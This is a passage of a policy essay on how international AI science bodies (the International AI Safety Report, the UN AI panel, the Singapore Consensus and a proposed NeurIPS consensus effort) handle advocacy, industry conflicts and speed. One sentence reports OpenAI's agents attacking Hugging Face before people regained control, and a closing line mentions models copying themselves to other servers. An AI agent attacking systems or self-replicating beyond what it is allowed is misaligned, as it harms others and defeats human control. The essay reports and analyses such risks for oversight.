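The panel has since published its first thematic brief, on AI agents. The Italian news article *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, from TecnoAndroid, reports that the panel wants governments to act now, without waiting for scientists to explain exactly how accidents could happen. If the article is accurate, the panel has come close to prescribing policy. Its preliminary report only described a dilemma, in which governments need evidence that may arrive too late to use. That description was already less balanced than the International AI Safety Report's, because it mentioned the risk of waiting but not the risk of acting too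 early.

### Bengio as chair and advocate

Bengio leads one of these bodies and co-chairs the other, and he has campaigned for restrictions on AI. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and the extinction statement that May, so governments knew his views when Britain announced in November that he would chair the safety report. He signed the petition for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, while his team was working on the report's second edition. He is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. LawZero will find it easier to raise money if people think other AI is dangerous.

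The petition creates the most direct conflict, because it makes scientific consensus on safety a condition for lifting the ban. The safety report and the UN panel would be obvious places to look for that consensus, so Bengio could help judge whether a condition he campaigned for has been met. A company that wanted the ban lifted could reasonably object.

Someone can advocate a policy in one setting and act as an honest broker in another, as Pielke did when he argued for a carbon tax while serving an expert committee. Bengio's opinions would be a problem if they could influence a report without anyone being able to correct it.

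The safeguards on the safety report's wording look fairly good. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread like a normal technology, is in the writing group, and the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan as well as Hinton and Russell, who are far more worried. The writers also say that AI progress could slow or plateau before 2030, which doesn't help the case for urgent restrictions. The sentence about current systems lacking dangerous capabilities is more convincing in a report chaired by Bengio than it would be coming from LeCun, because a statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's own position.

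The choice of topics is harder to check. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition no longer treats these as separate subjects and concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio writes that the change followed extensive consultation and that the narrower report complements the UN panel's work. That is plausible, but the change also gives more space to the dangers he campaigns about. Tucker and colleagues similarly complain that the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members, though they don't doubt anyone's integrity. Both bodies should publish their reasons for choosing topics, because reviewers can correct a bad sentence more easily than they can add a topic that was left out.

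Readers may mistake Bengio's own remarks for the panel's findings, even if he keeps his roles apart. A Reuters story that ran in The Standard as *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* introduces a list of "details from the preliminary report". One item is a remark by Bengio that science could not guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The story therefore presents his remark as a finding of the panel's 40 experts, but the panel's own sentence about guarantees covers only whether AI agents will violate instructions. The panel does warn elsewhere of possible "catastrophic outcomes", so Bengio was not contradicting his colleagues.

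In September 2026 Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* says he was the only speaker from outside industry, apart from countries' representatives. It describes him as both co-chair of the panel and "a leading advocate of AI safety". The article suggests that Ressa could have spoken for the panel instead. That would have been a simple way to keep the panel's findings separate from Bengio's opinions.

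The UN panel and the safety report have contributors in common, so readers shouldn't treat agreement between them as two independent findings. At least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, contributed to one or both editions of the report. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, contributed to the first edition.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials, including some from the United States and China, met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of that meeting and builds on the first International AI Safety Report. Bengio was again one of the leaders.

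"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" divides the research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that rivals could share because all of them would benefit, much as competing aircraft makers exchange safety information.

The participants agreed on what to study, not on how dangerous AI is. Their agreement is still useful, especially between countries that agree on little else about AI, and it can guide people who fund research. But the word "consensus" in the title could lead readers to cite the document as proof that scientists agree about the danger, when it only lists questions for research.

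### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to lead the search for scientific consensus on AI policy. The conference is one of the largest in AI research, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He argues that the field has many ways to produce evidence and a few ways to summarise it, of which the International AI Safety Report is the best, but no established way for researchers to reach agreement. He considers NeurIPS suitable because it is open to researchers from many fields and countries and has a strong reputation outside AI.

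He rejects the international AI summits because they change with politics. In 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke at one about the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. In 2025 her successor, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

Bommasani proposes three inexpensive trials. A standing group could work on consensus throughout the year and report at the conference. The conference could also invite papers that survey researchers' views or try to resolve conflicting evidence, and it could hold debates on disputed questions, with surveys before and after. He cites as a precedent a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and AI. Respondents gave their own answers and predicted their colleagues' answers, and they greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that larger models would solve practical problems. A similar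 survey about risk could show whether researchers misjudge how worried their colleagues are.

His two examples of possible topics are technical: which tests of AI models are reliable enough for regulators to use, and which models a law should cover. President Biden's executive order, for instance, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good indicator of risk.

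Some researchers would say that policy is not the conference's job. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already shapes scientific agreement through peer review, accepts papers on AI policy, and has widened its scope many times. These points show that NeurIPS could host the work, but not that its members would accept statements made in their name. A researcher who attends to present a paper on computer vision, for example, has not asked anyone to represent her views on regulation.

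Others would say that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC's long effort, that opponents can find common ground in things like better measurement, and that people can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty they can't yet resolve. The first reply is the weakest, because human extinction from AI has no equivalent of the temperature records that helped climate scientists agree. His proposal could work for questions about tests and thresholds, but he notes that experts disagree most about extreme risks.

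### How each body treats people from AI companies

All these efforts need companies' knowledge but have to keep companies from influencing the result. The IPCC has had the same problem, and some of its authors have worked for ExxonMobil.

| Body | What company employees can do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Review drafts | Writers can reject their comments |
| UN panel | Serve as members | Members declare interests and promise to take no instructions |
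| Singapore Consensus | Take part as contributors | The document covers only research priorities |
| NeurIPS, as proposed | Take part in reaching consensus | Conflict rules like those for reviewing papers |

The safety report does the most to keep companies out of the writing. It lists eighteen companies as reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but lists no writer as working for a frontier lab. One writer works for Apollo Research, which tests models for such labs, so the separation isn't complete. The report also names dozens of informal reviewers, including Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google, without giving their employers. The disadvantage is that the writers may know little about unreleased models beyond what companies choose to tell them.

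The UN panel lets company employees help write its findings. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Russia's Sberbank, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the members and raised a possible conflict of interest over the expert Russia nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

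Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the preliminary report. They compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the IPCC, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Even if a member promises to take no instructions from her employer, her salary and shares can still influence her. The panel should publish its members' declarations, as the medicines agency does, so that readers can use them to decide how much to trust the panel.

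The same applies to money from donors. The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't give amounts. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a tie is weaker than a job at either company, and it doesn't show that anyone changed the report because of it. Published declarations would have let readers judge the ties themselves rather than learn about them from an investigation.

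NeurIPS would have the most trouble with conflicts of interest. Bommasani acknowledges that industry is well represented among its attendees and leaders and provides much of its funding. He thinks the conference can manage this roughly as it does in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else. A large share of attendees would have a conflict over whether the law should cover the largest models, and the conference can't exclude them all.

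### Speed, compromise and influence

An IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. This leaves time for thorough review, but AI changes much faster than the climate. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the length would grow three- to eightfold in a year and at least a thousandfold in six. A report written at the start of a six-year cycle would describe systems that nobody used by the end.

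Annual reports also become outdated. The International AI Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, so its statement that current systems can't cause a loss of control came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The statement may still be correct, since people did regain control, but a reader would have to look elsewhere to check. The UN panel can respond to such events with thematic briefs, though Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny.

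Seeking agreement can also lead a panel to leave the worst possibilities out of its report. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because scientists could not agree on how to estimate it, so readers who took 59 centimetres as the worst case were mistaken. Bommasani mentions this general weakness of the IPCC. It is more serious for AI, where the dispute is mainly about extreme outcomes. Authors can avoid it by describing the outcome and saying that experts disagree about how likely it is. Vague wording, such as the UN panel's "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", also avoids the omission but fits almost any probability.

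Some critics think independence itself is a weakness. *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* argues that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". Governments find it harder to disown an IPCC summary after approving it line by line. Richer countries won the argument over government influence when the UN panel was negotiated. According to Oweke, who had represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, richer countries firmly opposed any channel for such influence, while developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel.

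The position of the United States gives this argument some support. American companies build many of the most capable models, and the country has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. Yet it voted against the panel and is not listed among the countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 safety report, though China is. Closer government involvement might not have changed this. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw from the IPCC, although American delegates had helped approve its summaries for decades.

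Governments could help choose the questions a panel answers without being allowed to edit the answers. They would find it harder to ignore answers they had asked for. The IPCC already lets governments help define what it assesses. A government could ask the UN panel, for example, whether any current model can copy itself to another company's servers.
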